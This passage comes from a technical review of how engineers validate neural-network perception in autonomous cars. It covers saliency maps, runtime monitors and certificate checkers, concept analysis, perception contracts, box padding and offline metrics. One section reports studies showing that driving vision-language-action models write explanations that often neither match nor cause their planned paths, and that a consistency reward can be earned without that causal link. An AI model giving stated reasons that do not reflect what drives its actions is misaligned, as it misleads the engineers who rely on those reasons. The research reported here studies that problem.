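Here s is a single number summarising the network's output, such as the steering value, and t is a target 0.1 away from the original output. The second term keeps x′ close to x, and the third discourages speckled changes. Of all the versions that achieve at least 80% of the intended change, the software picks the one that alters the pixels least. The map is the difference between x′ and x. The researchers make another map for the synthetic version of the scene, reduce both to a 16 by 16 grid and calculate the mean squared difference between them. A small value means the network relied on similar regions in both images.

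Their benchmark contains 96 photographs from the KITTI driving dataset. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene, guided by matching scenes from a virtual copy of KITTI. Three networks, for steering, drivable road area and lane lines, processed the images, which gave 2,880 comparisons. If similar outputs implied similar evidence, higher output agreement would accompany smaller differences between saliency maps, and the correlations in the table would be strongly negative.

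| Network | Correlation of output agreement with map difference | 95% interval | Correlation between two ways of measuring map difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | 0.11 |

All three correlations are weak, and the one for steering has the wrong sign. In 14.8% of comparisons, the synthetic image looked good and gave a similar output, but the maps differed strongly. That is slightly more than the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated. On another 60 image pairs, from scenes the generators had not trained on, the correlations were between −0.07 and −0.02.

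A weak correlation could also mean that the map difference is mostly noise. To check, the researchers trained one copy of the steering network to rely on a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the correct steering, and another to keep relying on the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output and could not be distinguished by that measure. The maps from the copy that used the patch differed from the original's 2.1 times as much as the other copy's did, and they concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance.

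This shows the method can detect a large change in what a steering network relies on. Its results for smaller changes are less certain, as the last column of the table indicates. When the researchers measured map differences using plain gradients instead, the two measurements agreed well for drivable area but hardly at all for steering and lane lines. The steering maps also kept a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals after the researchers fully randomised the network, so they partly reflect the image rather than what the network learned. The strongest evidence is therefore the drivable-area result, where the measurement is consistent and the correlation is still weak.

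The benchmark is also narrow, as its 96 photographs correspond to only three virtual scenes. The synthetic images often failed to reproduce the network's outputs. On a scale where 1 means identical outputs, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. A better simulator might preserve both outputs and evidence, but training the generators to preserve the evidence produced no significant improvement.

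Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a large map difference as a reason to inspect a simulated scene or exclude it from the evidence, but not taking a small one to mean that the simulation is valid. Screening the whole benchmark takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers can also group map differences by type of object. On average, poles, traffic lights and vegetation mattered less to the networks in synthetic images than in real ones, so engineers could start by checking how those objects are simulated. These groups come from labelled image regions, not from concepts inside the network.

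### Reading a plausible map

Suppose the saliency map for a stopped van shows the van as bright and the street as dark. The network may well have used the van, but an edge detector could produce a similar picture. Before relying on the map, an engineer needs to know whether the saliency method passes a randomisation check on this network and on scenes like this one.

Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake an Integrated Gradients map for a legitimate explanation even when the network was trained on random labels. They compared maps but didn't test analysts, so we can't tell from their work how often people would be fooled. Researchers could measure this by showing engineers maps from working and randomised detectors and asking them to tell the two apart.

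Even a faithful map shows where the evidence was but not what it was. *Signal or noise* gives the example of a highlighted wave in a heart trace, which might matter because of its height, shape or timing. Likewise, a bright area on the van could mean that the network used its outline, its brake lights or the shadow underneath. A network that relies on the shadow might miss the same van on an overcast day, and the map from a sunny day would not reveal this weakness.

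An implausible map can be more useful, because it suggests an experiment. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a detector used ski poles to recognise skis and a tap to recognise a sink. If a map suggests that a driving detector uses the kerb to recognise parked cars, engineers can paint over the kerb in the image and run the detector again. If the car's bounding box disappears, the kerb mattered in that image, provided the paint itself didn't cause the change. Repeating this on many images, with patches of the same size painted elsewhere for comparison, would show how often the detector depends on kerbs.

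Dark areas are harder to interpret. A steering network's map can be equally dark over a pedestrian whether the network missed the pedestrian or the pedestrian was standing safely on the pavement and was irrelevant to the steering.

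## Inspecting what the network computes between image and decision

Engineers can learn more by inspecting what the network computes between image and path than by looking at a saliency map. People can read some of these intermediate results, such as bounding boxes, lane lines, distances and maps of occupied space, but most are unlabelled activations. Some recent driving networks also generate written reasons for their decisions.

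### Checking readable outputs

Before release, engineers can compare readable outputs with reference data, for instance by checking predicted depths against lidar measurements. Errors in the reference data make this comparison less reliable. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the objects in 1,000 nuScenes images. Two people first relabelled the images by hand because earlier work had found errors in the dataset's labels.

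On the road, there is no ground truth to compare the network's output against, but simple rules can still catch some errors. For example, lane lines should be roughly parallel, and a parked car should not jump ten metres between frames. These rules catch only implausible errors. If the network has missed a pedestrian since the first frame, the rules won't flag the error, because an empty road is plausible.

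*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter check, using a runtime monitor meant to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. A monitor that interprets the sensor data itself can hardly meet all three requirements, because telling real obstacles from harmless reflections takes complex software. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so the paper has the main system, which may contain any neural network, propose an action and supply a certificate with evidence that the action is safe. A small, separate checker examines the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is not good enough. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the main system can select readings but can't invent them.

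In the lidar version, the certificate contains selected lidar points. Each point records where a laser pulse hit something, so the line from the sensor to that point must have been clear. Suppose the car needs 30 metres to stop. The checker confirms that every point is at least 30 metres away, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than, say, 20 centimetres. Any obstacle within 30 metres that was more than 20 centimetres wide and tall would have blocked at least one pulse, so the lane contains no such obstacle.

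Snowflakes also reflect laser pulses. The main system leaves those points out of the certificate, and the checker only has to confirm that the remaining points are dense enough. If the main system misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and drops its points, a gap appears and the checker rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tried both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches, and the checker made the right decision each time. The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that filters the snow and prepares the certificate. The researchers proved by hand that those 32 lines meet the specification.

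The guarantee doesn't cover objects thinner than the permitted gap, and the checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A more serious limit for camera-only cars is that a pixel, unlike a lidar point, doesn't show that the space in front of it is empty.

The camera version of the certificate therefore covers only lane lines. It contains the image, the two proposed lines and some image-processing settings. The checker first tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway. It then uses conventional image processing to look for bright or sharp-edged markings along them. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several lane errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct lines because the paint had faded or other cars hid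 it. The researchers give no rates for either outcome and have not formally verified this checker. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, long enough for a camera to record five frames.

In one example from Jackson and colleagues, a Tesla mistook sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line. The lines inferred from that image fail the geometric test, but a streak of light parallel to the real line could pass. To catch such cases, they added a check that uses lidar points to show whether the proposed lines lie on the ground. A camera-only car could not run this check. In one test, the combined checker rejected a raised strip of tape that looked like a normal lane line to the camera.

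### Whether the planner uses the readable output

Suppose tests show that a network draws a correct box around a stopped van 99.9% of the time. In a modular car this is direct evidence about the path, because the planner gets its information about the van only from the box. But in many end-to-end networks, the boxes come from a side branch, and the planner works from activations it shares with that branch. The accurate boxes show that those activations contain information about the van, but the planner may not use it.

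Engineers can test whether the planner relies on the bounding box around a van by deleting the box and leaving the image and everything else unchanged. If the new path runs into the van, the planner relied on the box. If the path still avoids the van, the planner had another source of information about it, and the accuracy of the boxes is only weak evidence of how well the car drives.

A driving model's design sometimes determines whether its written reasoning can affect the planned path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left the model OmniDrive out of their experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because its planner does not receive the written reasoning, so changing the text could not affect the path. They also describe a study by Song and colleagues in which planning could remain strong without written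 reasoning or even images, but got worse without the text inputs that accompany the images. A low path error on recorded drives therefore doesn't establish that a planner used the camera images.

The objection matters much less when engineers use a readable output to veto a path rather than explain it. If a map of occupied space shows something solid 20 metres ahead and the path goes through it, the car should brake whether or not the planner used the map. Certified Control works this way too, since its checker tests only whether the evidence supports the action. But if the map and the planner share activations, both will miss a pedestrian who left no trace in those activations.

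### Flagging unfamiliar activation patterns

Activations can show that an image is unfamiliar even if nobody knows what the numbers mean. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that reads a layer near the end of a network. Each neuron in that layer outputs zero or a positive number, which the monitor records as off (0) or on (1). If five neurons output 2.1, 0, 0.4, 0 and 1.3, the pattern is 10101.

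After training, the researchers ran all the training images through the network again and stored the pattern of each correctly classified image in a list for its class. In use, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with the list for the predicted class. Suppose the list for "car" contains 10101 and 10111, and the network classifies a scooter as a car with the pattern 01101. This pattern differs from the nearest stored one, 10101, in two positions, so the monitor raises an alarm only if it tolerates fewer than two differences.

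The table shows the results for a network that misread 1.19% of handwritten digits. The last two columns follow from the percentages that Cheng and colleagues published.

| Differences tolerated | Images flagged | Flags that were real errors | Errors caught | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

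Even the strictest setting missed almost a third of the errors, and the most tolerant one missed 84%. An alarm always means that the pattern was not on the list, but the network can still be wrong when the pattern is familiar. When the monitor tolerated three differences for stop signs, it flagged 4.58% of images, and 54.5% of the flags were real errors. Those percentages are very rough, since they fit a sample of about 240 images with six real errors among 11 flags. The researchers also applied the monitor to a network that picks out the car ahead on a highway, but reported no rates for it.

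False alarms at these rates would be a problem on the road. At 30 frames per second, a false alarm on 0.4% of frames means one about every eight seconds on average, although alarms would cluster because neighbouring frames are alike. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes even 1% as unacceptable for automated driving.

Some later monitors record more than whether each neuron is on or off. One variant in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) counts the neurons whose values fall outside their usual bounds and raises an alarm if there are too many. The same overview notes that the published methods generally don't specify which layer to monitor, or what to do about familiar-looking images that the network gets wrong. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that most of this work concerns classification. Cheng and colleagues'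 monitor needs a predicted class to choose a list, but a detector predicts no class for a pedestrian it has missed.

### Predicting missed objects from a detector's features

A second network can learn what a detector's activations look like when the detector is about to fail. This is a form of introspection, the term Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman use in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* for detecting a perception network's errors while the car drives.

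Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained such a network to predict missed objects. They trained a detector on driving images and froze it. They then ran it on other labelled images and marked a frame as bad if the detector missed at least one labelled object, meaning that no predicted box of the right class overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. They averaged the detector's activations at four depths for each frame and trained a small network to predict from these averages whether a frame was bad. They tested both networks on a third set of images.

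They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares their method with one that uses only the detector's confidence scores, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset.

| Images and detector | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, activations | Bad frames caught, confidence scores | Bad frames caught, activations |
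|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.91 | 82% | 79% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 69% | 80% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 58% | 87% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 | 84% | 97% |

Keser and Knoll report that the threshold catches 96.9% of bad frames, but not how many good frames also trigger an alarm. We can calculate a minimum from the AUROC, which is the probability that a random bad frame scores higher than a random good one. If a share s of good frames stays below the threshold, that probability is at least 0.969 × s. The AUROC was 0.716, so s can't exceed 0.716 / 0.969 = 0.74. At least 26% of good frames therefore triggered a false alarm, which is far too many for a car to brake or hand over control each time.

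Unlike uncertainty estimates for individual boxes, this kind of monitor can raise an alarm about a pedestrian the detector has missed completely. It also runs in less than a millisecond. But the alarm applies to the whole frame and doesn't show where the missed object is. During training, a distant parked car also counts as much as a child in the road. Some apparent false alarms in the study occurred because the detector had correctly found vehicles that nobody had labelled. The monitor learned from mistakes on images much like the test images, so it could perform worse in unfamiliar weather or a new city.

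### Looking for concepts in the activations

Neither kind of monitor reveals what the activations represent. Concept analysis tests whether some combination of them stands for something a person would recognise, such as a leg or a wheel. Suppose a layer outputs 2,048 numbers for each region of an image. Engineers collect regions with and without legs, and fit a list of weights v and a constant b so that

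v · a + b

is positive when the activations a come from a region with a leg and negative otherwise. The weights v define a direction in the space of activations. If the formula also works on new images, the network has information about legs in that layer.

Engineers can then check the network against common-sense rules. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview for the car-parts supplier Continental, gives the rule that a head implies a person. If the activations in one region indicate a head but the network reports no person there, it has probably missed someone. This test works on new images that nobody has labeled.

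A direction found this way can be an accident of the examples. With 200 examples and 2,048 numbers for each, there is almost always a direction that separates the examples perfectly, even if the labels "leg" and "no leg" are random. Engineers therefore have to test the direction on examples that weren't used to fit it. They can also fit the direction twice, on different examples, and measure the angle between the two results. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the directions are identical and, in 2,048 dimensions, typically within a few hundredths of zero if they are unrelated.

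Schwalbe presents no measurements of how stable such directions are. Because retraining can cause the rearrangement Salay and colleagues warned about, engineers would have to repeat the analysis after every update and check whether the new direction picks out the same image regions as the old one.

The network may also represent legs without using them to detect people. To test this, engineers can remove the leg direction v from the activations a, by subtracting (a · v) v when v has length 1, and check whether the person's box disappears. Alternatively, they can build the dependence into the network. In a concept bottleneck, one of the designs Schwalbe lists, the later layers receive only the scores for named concepts, so the decision must depend on those scores.

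### Driving models that write down their reasons

Vision-language-action models generate text about the scene and a path for the car. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025), a language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and generates a short explanation such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". A second network, the action expert, then generates a path covering about six seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) notes that the action expert has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images and the car's motion. It could therefore calculate a path without using the text.

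NVIDIA tried to train the model to keep its written decision and its path consistent. Software translated each path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the decision. The model received a reward of 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning with this and other rewards improved consistency by 37%. However, a model could also earn this reward by deriving both the text and the path from the images, without the path depending on the text.

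Alpamayo-R1 also planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. Learning to generate explanations may well improve a model's driving, but that doesn't mean a particular explanation caused a particular path.

Manalu and colleagues tested this dependence by editing the text and leaving the images unchanged. They deleted the text, changed its decision (for example, from "right" to "left"), or inserted the decision from another scene. Any rewording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras.

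| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

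The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Meaning clearly affected Alpamayo-1.5, however, a newer model with additional reinforcement learning. Changing its written decision moved the end of its path 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did. The average shift was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

A weak effect of the text on the planned path isn't necessarily bad for safety. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear and the images show a pedestrian, the planner should follow the images. But then the text doesn't explain the path, and it will mislead an engineer who relies on it to understand the car's decisions.

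The researchers also compared the unedited text with the path. When AutoVLA's text said left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. For Alpamayo-1.5 it did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, and for Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. Part of the difference may be due to the manoeuvres, since AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, while Alpamayo's text often describes small nudges. A nudge to the left on a road that curves right can still end on the right. Still, a monitor that rejected every path that did not end on the stated side would have rejected more than half of those 155 Alpamayo-1.5 paths.

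AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. The two probably agreed because the model derived both from the same images and instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the text caused the path.

In a further test, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object named in the text as the reason for the manoeuvre. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that these explanations depend on the images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

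*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about what influences the car in a scene. The share of questions a model answered correctly was only weakly correlated with the error in its planned paths (−0.1), but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship (95% interval about −0.6 to +0.5). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while the general model it builds on reached 71%. The benchmark counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which may explain part of that gap.

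They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations for one scene, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found a clear average effect over 349 driving events, so this scene is probably not typical.

### Answers without an image

If a model gives the same answer when the image is missing, the answer can't be evidence of what the model detected. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes with clean, corrupted or missing images. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the finding that when images are degraded or missing, models may still give plausible answers by relying on the question's wording or general knowledge. For example, "yes" is a safe guess when the question is whether a driver should slow down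 near a junction.

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) found the same problem in six small open models. Given a blank image, the models often produced confident driving advice instead of indicating that the image contained no information. When the researchers added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, each model changed only 13% to 39% of its answers. The ideal figure is well below 100%, because some answers, such as whether there is a traffic light, should stay the same when snow is added.

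Negating the questions in the weather test revealed a clearer weakness. Five of the six models answered only 37% to 52% of the negated questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. The sixth reached 73%. The best model had answered 78% of the original questions correctly, but those questions didn't test how little some of the models responded to the word "not".

These six models answered questions but did not drive. In the study by Manalu and colleagues, blanking the cameras moved the driving models' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, so those models did use their images. That test shows only that the images mattered overall, and a planner that followed lane markings but ignored a pedestrian could still pass it.

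## How precise detection must be for safe driving

Inspecting a network can show that it holds information about a van ahead, but not how exact that information has to be. If the "robustness over precision" view is right, coarse but dependable detection is enough, which makes validation easier. This view is strongest for a car that only has to brake for something in its own lane.

### Braking in time

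NIST's *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* adds the distance a car covers before it brakes to the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

The result is in metres, s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road (0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for wet in the paper). At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, a wet road triples the braking distance from 12.4 to 37.3 metres. Including the distance travelled during the reaction time, the car needs about 51 metres to stop in the wet, compared with 26 in the dry.

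If an obstacle is 60 metres ahead on the wet road, the car can stop with 9.3 metres to spare. If the software overestimates the distance by 10%, it places the obstacle at 66 metres. Even if this error makes the car start braking 6 metres too late, it stops 3.3 metres short of the obstacle. But if the software reports the obstacle two seconds late, the car travels another 27 metres at full speed before braking. This increases its total stopping distance to 77.5 metres, and it hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h.

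In this example, the car can tolerate a distance that is 15% too long or a delay of 0.7 seconds, but not both. That delay is well within the normal variation of real systems. The NIST paper cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds, for automated cars that Google and Mercedes-Benz tested in California.

A detector causes a long delay only if it misses the obstacle in many frames in a row. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that processes 20 images per second, misses an obstacle in 1% of them, and causes a crash only if it misses the obstacle for a full second. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 0.01^20, or 10^-40.

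The 10^-40 figure holds only if misses are independent, and on a real road they rarely are. Whatever hides an obstacle in one frame usually still hides it in the next. Kaul and colleagues found a vehicle that stayed undetected for 16 seconds, and in NIST's road test all five detectors missed a partly hidden stop sign for almost two seconds. If one approach in 100,000 involves such a lasting miss, the risk is 10^-5, not 10^-40.

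Innes and Ramamoorthy also made a more realistic estimate with a perception error model, which imitates a detector's mistakes without processing images. They used 37,498 labelled objects from KITTI to learn how often a camera-based detector misses an object, given its type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden. They then put this model into a simulated car that followed another at 70 km/h and braked hard only when it detected an obstacle within 10 metres. When the car in front stopped abruptly, the estimated probability of coming within 2 metres of it was about 5 × 10^-15. That estimate is still likely to be far too low for real roads, because the model samples misses independently in each frame once those four factors are fixed, and it leaves out weather and time of day.

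For braking, the share of frames in which a detector misses an object is a poor measure of safety. A more useful measure would be how long each obstacle in the car's path goes undetected while the car can still stop for it.

### Padding the box

Engineers can compensate for an imprecise bounding box by enlarging it. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) suggests calling a pedestrian detection safe if the predicted box contains the entire labelled box. The padding needed to achieve this can be calculated from the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes.

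Suppose the IoU of the predicted and true boxes is always at least a. The two boxes together cover at least as much area as the true box alone, so their overlap must fill at least a fraction a of the true box. The overlap can't be taller than the true box, so it must also be at least a times as wide. If the overlap is w wide, the true box is at most w/a wide, and it can extend past the overlap on one side by at most

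w/a − w = (1/a − 1) × w

Because the overlap is no wider than the predicted box, the true box can stick out on any side by at most (1/a − 1) times the width of the predicted box. The same holds for height.

This limit can't be tightened. If a predicted box covers exactly the left half of a car, the IoU is 0.5 and the car extends past the box's right edge by the full width of the box.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved the same result in a different form. They enlarge the box around its centre, which requires a factor of (2 − a)/a. They also measured how much a detector's boxes for cars had to be enlarged on simulated images from CARLA.

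| IoU is at least | Padding per side | Enlargement needed in the worst case | Largest measured | Average measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Most boxes need hardly any enlargement, but a few need far more, and the standard deviation doesn't capture these well. A factor chosen from the average and standard deviation can therefore be too small. At an IoU of 0.5, the average plus six standard deviations is 1.78, but the worst box in the same data needed 2.26, so a factor of 1.78 would have left part of a car uncovered.

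Planners usually keep some distance from obstacles, and Schuster and colleagues subtract this buffer from the padding. The largest car they consider can appear up to 7.43 metres wide when it stands at an angle. For this car, at an IoU of 0.5, a buffer of half a metre per side only reduces the factor from 3 to 2.87. At an IoU of 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 metres makes the padding unnecessary.

The proof covers flat boxes in a camera image, so it protects against sideways errors but not errors in distance. Engineers should estimate the distance before they enlarge the box. If the software infers distance from the box's height, enlarging the box by a factor of 1.22 makes a van 30 metres away appear about 25 metres away.

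Enlarging the detected box can't make up for a missed object, because there is no box to enlarge. Even when there is a box, the required padding grows without limit as the IoU approaches zero. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work.

IoU is also an awkward way to set a margin in metres, because the position error it allows depends on the object's size. Seen from above, a pedestrian's box might be half a metre square. If the detector places it 25 centimetres to one side, the IoU is 0.33 and the benchmark counts the pedestrian as missed. If it places a 12-metre truck 2 metres too far forward, the IoU is 0.71 and the detection passes even KITTI's threshold. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) instead compares the corners of the boxes, with a planning margin of 0.5 metres. A limit of that size would accept the pedestrian's box but reject the truck's.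 The paper also counts only objects that are in view and affect the car's plan, and it separates safe misdetections from unsafe ones.

### Perception contracts

Padding deals with one kind of error. A perception contract is a more general statement of how wrong perception may be before the car becomes unsafe. In Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a contract assigns to each true state x of the car and its surroundings a set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

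- Conformance: in every environment e that the contract covers, the real output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the car in a set R of safe states from which it can remain safe.

In the braking example, x is an obstacle 60 metres ahead on a wet road. M(x) could contain every reported distance up to 69 metres, because the car has 9.3 metres to spare. This would include a report of 40 metres, which would make the car brake early, but not a report of no obstacle. If the obstacle is 52 metres away, the contract allows an overestimate of only 1.3 metres. The required precision therefore depends on the situation, and engineers can calculate it before they test the detector.

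The car can't observe the true state while driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse to estimate which true states could have produced each perception output. The car then responds to the riskiest of those states. If perception reports a vehicle at 60 metres and the true distance could be anything from 50 to 65, the car drives as if it were 50.

A Bayesian neural network estimated these sets. Its weights are probability distributions, so repeated runs on the same input give a range of answers. It was trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. In the CARLA simulator, a car then had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. The 54 simulations covered every combination of three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

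With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With a camera-based vehicle detector and lane detector, the car collided or left its lane in 45 runs, and only the 9 runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe (73%) and left the other 9 safe. Those 33 runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by driving very slowly.

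Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the true state sometimes lay outside the estimated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The mathematical guarantee requires 100%, so it doesn't apply to the system they tested. The simulated car also had a depth camera, which supplied distances that a system with an ordinary camera would have to infer.

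The correction made all 15 unsafe runs safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same detectors in the same weather. Evidence that a detector is precise enough for one controller may therefore not hold for its replacement.

### Driving on boxes instead of outlines

*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) tested how much visual detail a car needs to drive. One network labelled every pixel of each camera image with a class, such as road or vehicle. A second network received only these labels, the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by imitating an expert program.

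The researchers first used perfect pictures from the simulator to isolate the effect of detail. Reducing 14 classes to 7 slightly improved the driving. With 14 classes, which included fences and vegetation, the car was more cautious and ran out of time more often. Removing pavements as well made little difference in light traffic. But when they also merged lane markings into the road, the share of successful trips fell from 67% to 29%.

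They then trained networks to produce the pictures, using 1,600 images labelled with six classes. One version learned from exact outlines, which would take an estimated 800 hours to label. The other learned from labels with plain boxes for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, which would take about 50 hours. The table shows the share of successful trips in a town that was new to both.

| Weather and traffic | Exact outlines | Boxes | Expert program |
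|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar weather, empty roads | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| Familiar weather, regular traffic | 77% | 82% | 91% |
| Familiar weather, dense traffic | 27% | 41% | 41% |
| New weather, empty roads | 95% | 79% | 96% |
| New weather, regular traffic | 75% | 71% | 92% |
| New weather, dense traffic | 29% | 32% | 45% |

In dense traffic, where detecting other road users matters most, boxes worked at least as well as outlines. Behl and colleagues suggest that rectangles are easier to learn from than ragged outlines. The large difference on empty roads in new weather is harder to explain, since those roads had few objects to box. Chance may have contributed, because each column shows results from a single trained network, and results varied by several points when the researchers repeated the training.

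This is real but limited evidence for coarse detection. Only the objects became boxes, while the road and lane markings kept their exact shapes. Even the expert program failed more than half of its trips in dense traffic. With so many failures, the experiment can show that boxes don't make a mediocre driver worse, but it can't detect an effect as small as one additional crash in a million miles.

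Coarse detection may also be easier to verify. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) analyses a conventional lidar algorithm that only has to establish that an obstacle exists, which makes it possible to derive mathematically what it can detect. Like the lidar version of Certified Control, the algorithm relies on direct distance measurements that a camera can't provide.

### Benchmark scores and actual driving

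A network that steers more exactly on recorded images does not necessarily drive better. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator. The correlation between a network's squared steering error and the share of trips it completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. The magnitude rose to 0.65 when they scored only whether the network chose left, straight or right. Two of the networks had similar errors on recorded images, but one crashed in every trial, typically by turning at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips.

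The coarser score lost its advantage in a later study. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 versions of a newer network on longer and busier routes. The correlation between the left-straight-right score and driving quality was only 0.22. A score that gave more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain had a correlation of 0.69, or 0.80 when an ensemble was used to estimate the uncertainty. One explanation is that a few difficult moments determine how well a car drives, and an average over mostly easy images hides them.

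Benchmark scores are more closely linked to driving performance for detectors than for these networks, which output steering or a path. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car and changed nothing else. The driving score in the table combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

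| Detector score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision (IoU of at least 0.7) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average precision, adjusted for heading errors | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Average precision depends on both finding objects and placing them exactly, so the table doesn't show which matters more. Accepting any detection whose centre was within a metre of the true one, instead of requiring an IoU of 0.7, raised the correlation with the driving score slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82, which hints that finding objects matters more. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.96. With only 16 detectors, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.81 runs from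 about 0.5 to 0.9.

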